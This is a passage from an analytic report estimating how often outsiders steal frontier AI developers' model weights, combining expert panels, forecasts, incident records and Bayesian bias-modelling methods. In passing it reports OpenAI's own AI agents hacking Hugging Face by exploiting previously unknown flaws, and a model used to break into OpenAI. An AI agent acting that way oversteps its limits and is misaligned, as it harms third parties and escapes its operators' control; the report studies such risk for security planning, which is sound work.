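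That calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, a 2026 paper, points out that one anomaly affecting several questions can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score. If five of the ten questions concerned ransomware in one unusual year, an expert could miss all five for the same reason. The paper also notes older criticisms, including that the weights are sensitive to which seed questions are chosen.

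With rare events, one high answer can dominate an equally weighted average. If eight experts say 1% and a ninth says 40%, the mean is 5.3% and the median is 1%. An analyst should report both, because the mean here mostly reflects one person's opinion.

### How accurate are security experts?

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, looked for signs of good calibration in four surveys with 271 participants. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration, but agreement with the other participants did, with an average correlation of 0.41. This is useful to anyone choosing a panel by job title, but a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in calibration. Agreement would also help little on a question where most experts may share the same mistake.

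In a smaller test, 15 experts judged what makes remote code execution attacks succeed. In these attacks, an intruder uses a software flaw to run their own code on somebody else's machine. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, by Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, compared the experts' answers with real attacks during a cyber defence exercise and found the answers fairly inaccurate. Weighting the experts by expertise probably improved the predictions.

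*Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) used Cooke's method to combine experts' estimates of the chance of success in 24 scenarios. The weighted estimates ranged from 15% to 67% for attacks on servers and from 43% to 67% for attacks on users' machines. *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reports 1,223 attempted attacks on 204 vulnerable machines. Only eight succeeded (0.7%), all using the same piece of attack software.

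The lowest expert estimate for servers is about 23 times that measured rate. The experts could still be right, because the later experiment used ready-made attacks without adapting them to the target, as a novice might. But the gap suggests that a question about "the success rate of an attack" is nearly useless unless it specifies the attacker's skill.

#### From common events to rare ones

Seed questions need known answers, so they tend to concern common events. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019), for example, included a seed question about the number of new types of ransomware in the past year. Somebody who reads industry reports closely could answer that well and still know nothing about how often a foreign intelligence service targets model weights.

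Small probabilities are also hard to test. If an expert gives a 2% chance to each of 50 independent events, one should happen on average. If the true chance were 5%, the chance of seeing one event or none would still be 28%. Ten or twenty seed questions can expose ranges that are far too narrow, but they can't show whether an expert's 2% should have been 5%.

Better seed questions might come from a developer's own penetration tests. Experts could predict how far the testers will get and how long the defenders will take to notice them, and the developer would know the answers within weeks. These questions would at least concern the right defences, though they wouldn't test what experts know about how often spies try to break in.

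### Breaking the risk into parts

Instead of asking for the probability of a theft directly, an analyst can ask about the steps that lead to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six stages for doing this with AI-related risks:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step, and the harm.
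3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without useful AI.
4. Choose measures of AI ability, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had AI of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The method's creators tested one expert reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than estimating an unknown rate.

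*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, including espionage by the most capable states, a language model simulated five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

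The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. Disagreement about quantities is a problem for estimating theft, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows much about the number of serious attempts on AI developers.

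The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Its estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Lorenz and Fritz report better results on questions with known answers. Their panels of AI models predicted how well AI agents would score on three hacking benchmarks, and the two leading models' predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98. But the panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panels also had access to other agents' scores on the same tests, and no comparable data exist for thefts of weights.

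#### Errors multiply

Suppose experts estimate that five groups would each attack a given developer 0.2 times a year, with a 30% chance of getting in, a 30% chance of then reaching the weights and a 30% chance of then copying them out. The rate is

5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If each of the five estimates could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the rate could be wrong by a factor of about 12 either way. If the experts' estimates are all three times too high, their product is 243 times too high.

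The December 2025 method also leaves out routes to success that nobody has modelled, so its total is too low. Breaking down the risk is still useful for showing where experts disagree, but it doesn't by itself make the final number more accurate.

### From quantiles to a gamma prior

Murray and colleagues fitted beta distributions to probabilities. For quantities, they used PERT distributions, a related type with a fixed minimum and maximum. A PERT distribution makes a poor prior for a theft rate, because no number of thefts could move the estimate above the maximum. A gamma distribution avoids this problem because it has no maximum, and an analyst can fit one by hand from a median and a 95th percentile.

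The ratio of those two figures determines the shape, a. Dividing the second column below by the elicited median then gives b.

| Shape a | Median when b = 1 | 95th percentile divided by median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.67 | 2.0 |

Suppose a panel's median is 0.03 thefts per developer-year and its 95th percentile is 0.13. The 95th percentile is 4.3 times the median, so a is 1 and b is 0.69/0.03, or 23. The prior is Gamma(1, 23), which gives an annual probability of theft of 4.2%. The prior's 5th percentile is 0.002, and the analyst should ask the panel whether that seems right. If the experts think the rate is almost certainly above 0.01, a gamma with this shape doesn't describe their view.

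Two misunderstandings can distort the fit. First, research cited by Murray and colleagues shows that people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value instead of the median. For Gamma(1, 23) the most likely value is zero, so the question should ask for a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Second, an analyst can misread how sure an expert is of a range. If the expert is 60% sure, the ends of the range are roughly the 20th and 80th percentiles. With a shape of 1, treating an upper end of 0.08 as the 95th percentile instead of the 80th cuts the prior mean from 0.050 to 0.027.

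### Counting the same record twice

Updating Gamma(1, 23) on 24 developer-years with no known theft halves the annual probability, from 4.2% to 2.1%. But this probably counts the absence of known thefts twice, because the experts already know about it. Under the December 2025 method, they also receive base rates and incident reports.

An analyst can't remove the record from this prior by subtracting its exposure, because that gives b = 23 − 24 = −1, which is impossible. Experts who started from a gamma prior with a shape of 1 and fully counted 24 clean developer-years would have ended up with a b above 24. This panel must have given the record less weight, perhaps because its members think many thefts stay hidden.

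The cleanest solution is to treat the panel's answer as a posterior and update it only on what happens after the elicitation. The analyst should therefore keep a dated list of every incident the experts saw. Alternatively, the panel can estimate things the record of thefts doesn't show, such as how many groups are attempting theft. Asking experts to imagine what they would have said in January 2023 seems much less reliable, since they can't forget what has happened since.

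If neither approach is possible, the analyst can at least report the range. The estimate is 4.2% if the analyst counts none of the record a second time, 2.8% if they count half of it and 2.1% if they count all of it.

### Published forecasts of theft

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, includes anonymous polls from AI security workshops. Metaculus, a site that combines people's probability forecasts, has run questions on the subject, including *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* and *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022). On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price serves as a probability. Its markets include *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* and *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…*.

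| What has to happen | Before | Date of figure | People | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state steals frontier weights from a US company | 2030 | November 2024 | 27 | 78% agree that it "most likely" will |
| Somebody confirms that the agents in the Hugging Face incident took OpenAI weights | 2027 | September 2026 | 14 | 7% |
| Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a theft of its weights in a cyberattack | 2027 | May 2026 | 36 | 41% |
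| An authoritative source blames a Russian actor for stealing a large developer's weights | 2030 | December 2025 | 3 | 50% |
| A leak or hack makes the weights of Meta's OPT-175B public | 2023 | 2022 | 57 | 1% (did not happen) |

The 78% in the first row is the share of people who agreed with a statement, not a probability. Of the 27 people, 21 agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed. If agreeing means a probability above 50%, being neutral means exactly 50% and disagreeing means below 50%, the group's average probability could be between 46% and 89%. Spread evenly over six developers and the five years to the end of 2029, that is 0.02 to 0.07 thefts per developer-year. This is roughly consistent with the earlier estimates, although the poll also covers thefts by insiders working for a state. People who attend AI security workshops may also be unusually worried about theft.

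Dean's second poll, of ten people in January 2025, is one of the few sources that bear on detection. The respondents gave a 46.9% chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. If detection delays are exponentially distributed with Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, only 16% of intrusions would be discovered in that time. The respondents may have expected intelligence agencies to learn of a theft before the victim did, in which case it might not become public.

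The 7% figure is about OpenAI's own agents, which the running example doesn't count. Those agents were capable enough to use at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the figure is weak evidence even about that incident, because it comes from only 14 forecasters and under four months were left for confirmation.

The Manifold prices are even weaker evidence. The 50% price on Russian theft means little because the market had only three traders. In the larger market, an automated trader whose own estimate was 18% moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6% by betting 78 units of play money. A 41% chance over the remaining eight months implies about 0.2 announced thefts per developer-year across the four developers. At that rate, the chance of no announcement in the market's first two and a half years would have been only 13%.

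#### Theft and disclosure

Like the record of known thefts, questions that depend on public confirmation reveal only a product. Ignoring false reports,

P(yes) = P(theft) × P(confirmed in time, given a theft)

One trader might think a theft has a 30% chance of happening and a 10% chance of being confirmed if it does, while another puts those chances at 10% and 30%. Both should price a confirmed theft at 3%, even though the first thinks a theft is three times as likely as the second does.

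The deadline lowers the price further, because some thefts become public only after it. If half of all thefts eventually became public, with a median delay of 122 days, only 29% of the thefts in a calendar year would be public by the end of that year. A 10% price at the start of the year for a confirmed theft anywhere in the group would then correspond to a 31% chance of at least one theft that year. If every theft eventually became public, with the same delay, the same price would correspond to a 17% chance.

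Resolved questions don't yet show who is good at forecasting thefts. The OPT-175B question resolved "no", but that result was only 1.1 times as likely under the 1% forecast as under a forecast of 10%, so it is weak evidence of skill. LLaMA leaked about two months after the question closed. Questions about ordinary break-ins at AI developers would resolve "yes" more often, so analysts could use them to test forecasters better before relying on their forecasts of weight theft.

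## How can sources with different biases be combined?

Public records, incident-response firms and expert panels give different figures for how often intruders succeed, because each source is biased in its own way. Bayesian evidence synthesis combines them by assuming one underlying rate and giving each source an equation that describes how it distorts that rate. Averaging the figures would average their biases too.

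### One rate, three equations

The detection probability q covers both finding a theft and making it public, and here it helps to separate the two. Let q₁ be the chance that anyone finds a theft, q₂ the chance that a theft becomes public once found, and q₃ the chance that the victim then hires a particular incident-response firm. For a theft rate of λ over T developer-years:

- expected number of public thefts = λT × q₁ × q₂
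- expected number of cases at the firm = λT × q₁ × q₃
- ln(expert estimate) = ln λ + bias + random error

The first two counts follow Poisson distributions. In the third equation, a bias of 0.69 means that experts tend to give twice the true rate. If the sources are independent, the analyst multiplies their likelihoods together:

posterior ∝ prior × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Comparing public thefts with the firm's cases can show that q₂ is twice q₃, but it can't reveal q₁, because q₁ appears in both of the first two equations. If thieves became so skilled that victims found only a tenth as many thefts, both counts would fall to a tenth. The expert equation is the only one without q₁, but even experts learn mostly from intrusions that somebody found.

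Suppose that no theft is public after 24 developer-years and that the firm reports no cases either. Let q₁ and q₂ be 0.5 and q₃ be 0.25. The public record is then equivalent to 24 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6, developer-years of perfect observation, and the firm's record is equivalent to 3. Combined, they are equivalent to 7.5 rather than 9, because some thefts would have appeared in both. A panel that does not use the public record estimates 0.05 thefts per developer-year, which could be too high or too low by a factor of about seven.

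The panel's estimate alone gives a 7.5% annual probability of theft from one developer. The next table shows the results of adding the two clean records under different assumptions.

| Assumed distortions | Annual probability |
| --- | --- |
| None: every theft becomes public and experts are unbiased | 3.0% |
| The values above, with unbiased experts | 4.7% |
| The values above, with experts' estimates twice the true rate | 2.9% |
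| The values above, with experts' estimates half the true rate | 7.2% |
| q₁ of 0.1 instead of 0.5, with unbiased experts | 6.5% |

The first and third rows nearly agree only by luck. Ignoring hidden thefts lowers the estimate here about as much as ignoring experts' exaggeration raises it.

A developer's own security alarms could supply a fourth equation. In *Security Events and Vulnerability Data for Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, Allodi and Massacci used data from a large financial institution to estimate the probability of attack. Their method covers only untargeted attacks by automated tools, so it would be of little use to a planner estimating the threat from spies who want model weights.

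### How epidemiologists count hidden infections

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with undiagnosed infections. *A Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Approach to Estimate Disease Prevalence in Hard-To-Reach Populations* (2018), a study of hepatitis C in New York, traces its method to a 2002 synthesis of HIV data by Ades. Ades and Sutton reviewed such methods in 2006. *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues, 2014) describes the version used for the UK's official HIV estimates since 2005. Its equation for the number of diagnosed people includes a factor for under-reporting, which serves the same purpose as q₂.

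*Trends in undiagnosed HIV prevalence in England* (Presanis, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used a later version to estimate that the number of people with undiagnosed HIV fell from 11,600 in 2013 to 5,900 in 2019. The 95% credible interval for 2019 is 4,400 to 8,700, which is narrow for a number nobody can observe directly.

According to De Angelis and colleagues, the British data include anonymous surveys that test people for HIV whether or not they have a diagnosis. Data on AI developers lack this advantage. The equivalent would be for independent investigators to search several developers' systems for old intrusions, including developers that don't suspect any.

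Poland had weaker data. In *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate HIV prevalence*, Rosinska, Gwiazda and colleagues (2015) estimated how many men who have sex with men had HIV there at the end of 2009 by combining a register of diagnosed cases, results from voluntary testing centres, an internet survey and a household survey.

The first model assumed that every source was unbiased. Fitting the sources together required an estimate that only 0.8% of men have sex with men, which conflicted with the household survey. A revised model added bias terms to allow for the possibility that the internet survey and the testing centres attracted men at higher risk.

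| Assumption | HIV prevalence (95% interval) | Share undiagnosed (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the internet survey is biased | 9.9% (7.6% to 12.5%) | 93.1% (88.9% to 95.9%) |
| Both are biased, by unrelated amounts | 1.6% to 11.0% | 58.8% to 95.0% |
| Both are biased by the same amount | 2.3% (1.4% to 3.9%) | 68.3% (59.3% to 76.1%) |

The first and last models fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of prevalence differ by a factor of four. Rosinska and colleagues chose the last one for sensible reasons from outside the model. Men who come forward for testing tend to be at higher risk, and doctors should have seen more late-stage cases if over 90% of infections were undiagnosed. The narrow interval still depends on assuming that the two biases are equal. An analyst with two biased sources on AI developers would face the same choice, with less outside knowledge to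 settle it.

### Discounting a source or modelling its bias

The simplest way to handle a doubtful source is to give it less weight. In a power prior, which *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* describes, the analyst raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 ignores the data and a value of 1 counts them in full. For x incidents in T firm-years,

(λ^x exp(−λT))^a₀ = λ^(a₀x) exp(−a₀λT)

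A discount of 0.2 turns 10 incidents in 100 outside firm-years into 2 incidents in 20 firm-years. Adding these to the three known break-ins by hostile outsiders in 24 developer-years gives 5/44, or 0.114 per developer-year. The rate is 0.125 without the outside data and 0.105 with the outside data at full weight.

Partial pooling also limits the influence of outside data, but it estimates their weight from how much groups differ. With a fixed power prior, the analyst picks the weight, a₀. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* warns that a₀ can be hard to elicit, and *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating the analysis with several fixed values. Some analysts set weights by type of study. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a scheme by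 Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2.

Discounting outside data can't correct a rate that is too high or too low, because it reduces incidents and firm-years by the same proportion. A discount factor of 0.2 turns 10 incidents in 100 firm-years into 2 in 20, and the rate is still 0.1. Discounting also does little to limit the influence of a very large dataset. The same factor reduces 10,000 outside firm-years to 2,000, which is still 83 times as many as in the AI developers' own record.

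An explicit bias term deals with both problems:

ln(outside rate) = ln λ + ε

The analyst gives ε a distribution. A mean of 0.69 (the natural log of 2) implies that outside firms probably have about twice the AI developers' rate, so the analyst halves the outside rate to estimate the developers' rate. The standard deviation expresses doubt about that adjustment. If it is 1, the outside data provide only about as much information as one or two incidents, however many firms they cover. This is because more data about banks, for example, make the estimate of the banks' rate more precise but don't show how AI developers differ from banks.

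In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) applied bias terms to eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm later babies. Many of the studies compared treated women with women from earlier years. The four researchers each judged how far every flaw could have shifted each study's result, and they judged rigour separately from relevance. The same separation would be useful for cyber data. Cyentia's database, for example, needs one term for rigour because it misses hidden intrusions, and another for relevance because it mostly covers firms without model weights.

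Adjusting for bias hardly changed the injection's estimated effect, from a 72% reduction in the odds of developing antibodies to 75%, but it almost tripled the variance. Turner and colleagues compare ignoring bias to overcounting rare events, and calculate that the adjustment shrank the evidence from the equivalent of about 90 events to about 35. The four sets of judgements gave similar reductions, from 69% to 75%, though the researchers had first agreed on a list of each study's flaws. They also treated biases in different studies as independent, and acknowledge that this probably made the adjustment too small.

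### Counting what is on neither list

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of the next catch already have marks. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases are on both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a press archive and an incident-response firm each list 40 intrusions, and 16 are on both lists. The firm's list contains 40% of the intrusions in the archive. If it also contains 40% of all intrusions, there were 100 in total, and 36 are on neither list.

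The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous intrusions break this assumption because they tend to reach every list. Suppose 50 of the 100 intrusions are conspicuous, with a 70% chance of reaching each list, and 50 are quiet, with a 10% chance. Each list still has 40 cases on average, but about 25 are now on both. The formula gives a total of 64, which implies that 9 intrusions are missing from both lists, when the true number is 45. If the quiet intrusions had no chance of reaching either list, the estimate would omit them.

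The estimate can also be too high if victims that hire an incident-response firm are better at keeping their names out of the press, because fewer intrusions would then appear on both lists. Failing to recognise the same intrusion on both lists also inflates the estimate, and this is likely when records are anonymised.

Presanis and colleagues use a capture-recapture estimate of how many people in England inject drugs only as a lower bound, and allow the true number to be up to four times as high. The method gives no answer for thefts of model weights, because every list of known thefts is empty and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It could be useful for ordinary break-ins at large companies if incident-response firms shared enough detail to match cases.

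### Two collections of losses from the same year

The Cyentia Institute's 2025 study shows how much the choice of source can matter. It compares losses from 2024 incidents in the institute's usual database, which draws on public records, with those in Feedly's collection from news coverage.

| | Public records | News coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median loss | $950,000 | $28.5 million |
| 95th percentile | $40.6 million | $786.9 million |
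| Rank of supply-chain compromise among ways in | 9th | 3rd |

The study mistakenly gives the 30-fold gap between these medians as the gap from its historical median of $603,000, which is actually 47-fold.

Cyentia's explanation is that its main supplier of loss data serves insurers, who care about small losses as well as large ones, while news outlets focus on major breaches. It also suspects that reporters look harder for supply-chain attacks than companies do when writing official disclosures.

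If both sets of losses are roughly lognormal, we can estimate how strongly the news favours large losses. When a loss was ten times as large, its chance of entering the news-based collection, relative to its chance of entering the public-record database, was four to seven times as high. We can't work out the true median from this. If public records also favour large losses, the typical incident costs less than $950,000, but if victims leave out many of their costs, it could cost more.

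Combining an incident rate with a share of large losses from a different population can produce a large error. About 2% of losses in the public-record data would exceed $100 million, compared with 27% in the news-based data. At the earlier rate of 0.33 incidents per developer-year, the 2% share implies a loss that large about every 145 years at each developer, and the 27% share implies one about every 11 years. The 11-year figure is wrong even if every news report is accurate, because the rate counts minor incidents that the news-based share leaves out. An analyst could still use news coverage to find the largest losses, but should take the number of incidents and the share above $100 million from the same population.

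### Double counting and conflict

Double counting can happen with experts who already know the record, and also when an analyst multiplies the likelihoods of two sources that share evidence, such as a public list and an industry report based on it.

Turner and colleagues found three studies that had used the same group of untreated women, and kept only the first. Rosinska and colleagues couldn't tell which men appeared in more than one source, so they chose dates that kept the overlap small and then treated the sources as independent. For intrusions, the best protection against counting the same one twice is a list that gives each event an identifier and records every source that mentions it.

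Sources can also contradict each other. One check is node-splitting, which Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, describe and extend. The analyst estimates the same quantity twice, once from one source and once from all the others, and calculates P, the probability that the first value is at least as high as the second. The conflict p-value is

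2 × min(P, 1 − P)

A small value means the sources disagree by more than chance would easily explain. Suppose the public record shows three break-ins in 24 developer-years, while a thorough investigation of another 24 developer-years at similar companies finds 11. With uniform priors, P is 1.8% and the conflict p-value is 3.5%. The conflict disappears if only a quarter of break-ins become public, or if the investigated companies were four times as easy to break into, and the check can't show which explanation is right.

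Checking every part of a large model for conflict between sources produces false alarms (*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, 2013). With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

A bigger concern in estimates for AI developers is bias that the sources share, because comparing the sources won't reveal it. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they would have gone wrong in different ways. If the press, incident-response firms and experts all overlook the quietest intruders, their figures will agree and all be too low.

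### Are bias terms just guesses?

The main objection to evidence synthesis is that analysts often have to guess the bias terms. Villner and Bottai warn that if experts misjudge a study's biases, their mistakes will carry over into the combined estimate. Readers can also mistake a guess for a measurement when it is part of a model with many equations.

The usual reply is that leaving out a bias term amounts to guessing that the bias is exactly zero. An analyst who calculates a rate from public thefts alone has set both q₁ and q₂ to 1, and few security experts would defend those values. This is a good argument for including bias terms, but it doesn't support any particular value for them. The Polish study suggests how to handle that uncertainty. When several assumptions about bias fit equally well, the analyst should publish the result under each one and explain any preference among them.

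In Manski's method, which Villner and Bottai also review, the analyst turns each source into an interval wide enough to allow for its plausible biases, and keeps only the values that lie in every interval. The analyst doesn't have to give the biases a probability distribution. Suppose the clean record allows 0 to 0.63 thefts per developer-year (if q is at least 0.2), experts' answers allow 0.01 to 0.3, and other industries' records allow 0.002 to 0.1. The overlap is 0.01 to 0.1, or an annual probability of 1.0% to 9.5%. Its lower end comes only from the experts and its upper end only from the other industries, so a single interval that is too narrow could exclude the true rate.

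## What annual probability can be defended for a frontier AI developer?

Combining the corrections from the earlier sections gives a middle estimate of about a 3% chance per year that an outside intruder steals a given developer's weights, and about a 23% chance per year of any hostile break-in. Other reasonable assumptions give 1% to 15% for theft and 12% to over 70% for a break-in.

### The model

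1. Definition: an event counts if it meets the written definition, whether or not anyone notices it. Let x be the number of known campaigns that do.
2. Exposure: six developers over the four years from 2023 to 2026, or 24 developer-years.
3. Delay: events take a median of 122 days to become known, which leaves E = 21.1 effective developer-years.
4. Detection: each campaign has a chance q of ever becoming known.
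5. Clustering: each campaign reaches M of the six developers on average.
6. Prior: the rate per developer, λ, starts as Gamma(a, b).

The number of known campaigns then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λqE/M. The posterior is Gamma(a + x, B), where B = b + qE/M, and the annual probabilities are

one developer: 1 − (B/(B + 1))^(a+x)

at least one of six: 1 − (B/(B + 6/M))^(a+x)

This example estimates the probability of weight theft using the middle planner's prior, Gamma(1/2, 10), with q = 0.5 and M = 1.5. The record is equivalent to 21.1 × 0.5/1.5, or 7.0, developer-years of perfect observation. Adding the prior's 10 gives B = 17.0, so the annual probability is 2.8% for one developer and 10% for the group.

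### What goes into the two counts

For theft of weights, x is 0. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports that count only up to December 2025, so using 0 assumes that no theft has come to light since. Stopping at the end of 2025 would give 15.1 effective developer-years and raise the estimate from 2.8% to 3.2%.

The second definition covers any serious unauthorised access, meaning a hostile outsider got into a developer's own systems. The three known cases are the breaches of the OpenAI forum and Microsoft's emails, and the TanStack attack on OpenAI. OpenAI also refers to an earlier incident involving Axios, a software library, so the count may be too low.

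The count of intrusions excludes several borderline cases. One is the accidental exposure of source code for Anthropic's Claude Code, which *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, dates to March 2026. It is excluded because nobody had to break in to see the code.

This estimate excludes the Mythos case because, as The Next Web reports, Anthropic found no sign that the users got beyond a supplier's environment. Hacktron's entry into OpenAI was serious, but the researchers had permission. 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, says that the code the researchers could reach included OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights.

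The model uses M = 1 for break-ins because each of the three campaigns reached only one of the six developers. This value depends on which developers are included. The TanStack campaign also reached Mistral, so adding Mistral as a seventh developer would give four victims across three campaigns and raise M to 1.33.

Even "the group of six" is ambiguous without a list of names. According to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also has six members, but they include Amazon instead of xAI.

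### The results

Each cell gives the annual probability for one developer, with the probability for at least one of the six in brackets. The theft rows use M = 1.5.

| Event and prior | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft, optimist, Gamma(1/2, 50) | 0.8% (3.0%) | 0.9% (3.3%) | 1.0% (3.7%) |
| Theft, middle, Gamma(1/2, 10) | 2.1% (7.8%) | 2.8% (10%) | 4.1% (14%) |
| Theft, pessimist, Gamma(2, 10) | 8.3% (28%) | 11% (34%) | 15% (45%) |
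| Theft, Jeffreys | 3.7% (13%) | 6.4% (20%) | 24% (49%) |
| Break-in, tight outside prior, Gamma(5, 50) | 12% (51%) | 20% (71%) | 65% (99%) |
| Break-in, loose outside prior, Gamma(0.5, 5) | 14% (55%) | 23% (73%) | 68% (98%) |
| Break-in, Jeffreys | 16% (62%) | 27% (79%) | 74% (99%) |

The outside priors describe known incidents at other companies. The break-in rows therefore assume that the same share of incidents stays hidden at those companies as at AI developers, so B = q(b + E).

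The estimate in the middle theft row is close to the low end of Dean's workshop poll, which implied 0.02 to 0.07 thefts per developer-year. A planner should ignore the Jeffreys figure of 24%, because that prior is unreliable when q is low.

### Which assumption matters most?

The next table gives results for one developer, changing one assumption at a time. The baseline uses q = 0.5, the middle prior for theft and the loose outside prior for break-ins.

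| Assumption | Values tried | Theft | Break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None changed | | 2.8% | 23% |
| Developers counted | 10 to 4 | 2.2% to 3.2% | 16% to 29% |
| Delay | None to long-tailed | 2.7% to 3.0% | 21% to 26% |
| Developers reached per campaign, M | 1 to 6 | 2.3% to 4.0% | Not varied |
| Known break-ins | 2 to 5 | Not relevant | 17% to 33% |
| Detection probability, q | 0.9 to 0.1 | 2.1% to 4.1% | 14% to 68% |
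| Prior | Lowest to highest | 0.9% to 11% | 20% to 27% |

For theft, the estimate depends far more on the prior than on anything else. The middle planner's estimate ranges only from 1.4%, if the record of 24 developer-years is treated as perfect evidence, to 4.7%, if it is treated as no evidence at all.

The estimated rate of break-ins depends mostly on detection and very little on the prior. Three events are enough to roughly estimate the rate of known break-ins, but the true rate is the known rate divided by q, the share of break-ins that become known. If q were 0.1, there would have been about 30 break-ins in four years, 27 of which never became known. That seems too many for criminals, who often announce themselves, but it is harder to rule out for spies.

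The record is only weak evidence about which prior is right for theft. It favoured the optimist over the pessimist by more than nine to one before the corrections, but by less than three to one with q = 0.5 and M = 1.5. An analyst who began with equal confidence in all three planners would now give them weights of 46%, 37% and 17%, and estimate 3.3% for one developer and 11% for the group. Over half of the 3.3% comes from the pessimist, despite the 17% weight.

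Security reviews are some evidence against the optimist's estimate of one theft per developer every 100 years. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3 on RAND's scale, which is slightly worse than the rating Faisal gives.

### How much are old years worth?

The absence of known intrusions in 2023 is weaker evidence about 2027 if attackers have since become more capable or more interested. Meserole told the US Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of their operations. He also argued that AI hacking skills had followed a long trend instead of jumping suddenly. If so, it makes more sense to give older years gradually less weight than to discard all data from before a particular model's release.

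Hacktron's break-in shows how quickly an attacker's tools can improve. According to 凤凰网, the researchers first failed to get a working attack from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found a way in. This is one case, and the older model might also have succeeded with another day's work.

The motive for theft is also strong. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a country could erase years of another's technological lead by stealing a frontier model.

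Defences improve too. The two OpenAI devices in the TanStack attack lacked new settings that would have blocked the malicious package, and OpenAI was already installing those settings across the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI's president used an AI tool to find 13 security issues on his own website in about 15 minutes. The rate of theft has therefore probably changed, but the direction is less clear.

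One response is to count 2023 and 2024 at half weight, which cuts the effective exposure from 21.1 to 15.1 developer-years and raises the middle theft estimate from 2.8% to 3.2%. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, the exposure falls to 8.5 developer-years and the estimate rises to 3.7%.

The same discounts lower the break-in estimate only from 23% to 21%, because they reduce both the number of old break-ins and the exposure.

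Discounting makes the record weaker evidence but doesn't account for growth in the rate. An analyst who expects the rate to double every year should include that growth in the model. The four years then count as only 4.3 developer-years at the 2027 rate, and the estimate is 4.1%. This estimate assumes the middle prior describes the 2027 rate. If the prior described the 2023 rate instead, the forecast would be much higher.

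### What one confirmed theft would change

The table uses q = 0.5 and M = 1.5 and adds one confirmed theft to the same four years. Group figures are again in brackets.

| Prior | No known theft | One confirmed theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 0.9% (3.3%) | 2.6% (9.7%) |
| Middle | 2.8% (10%) | 8.2% (27%) |
| Pessimist | 11% (34%) | 16% (47%) |
| Equal initial confidence in all three | 3.3% (11%) | 12% (36%) |

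A single theft would justify a large change in the estimate. It raises the last row by a larger factor than any other, because it raises each planner's estimate and also shifts weight to the pessimist, whom the evidence would then favour over the optimist by five to one.

### Checking the model

The priors can be checked against the clean record. With q = 0.5 and M = 1.5, the chance that at least one theft campaign would have become known by now is 66% under the pessimist's prior, 23% under the middle prior and 6% under the optimist's. The clean record is therefore not very surprising under any of them.

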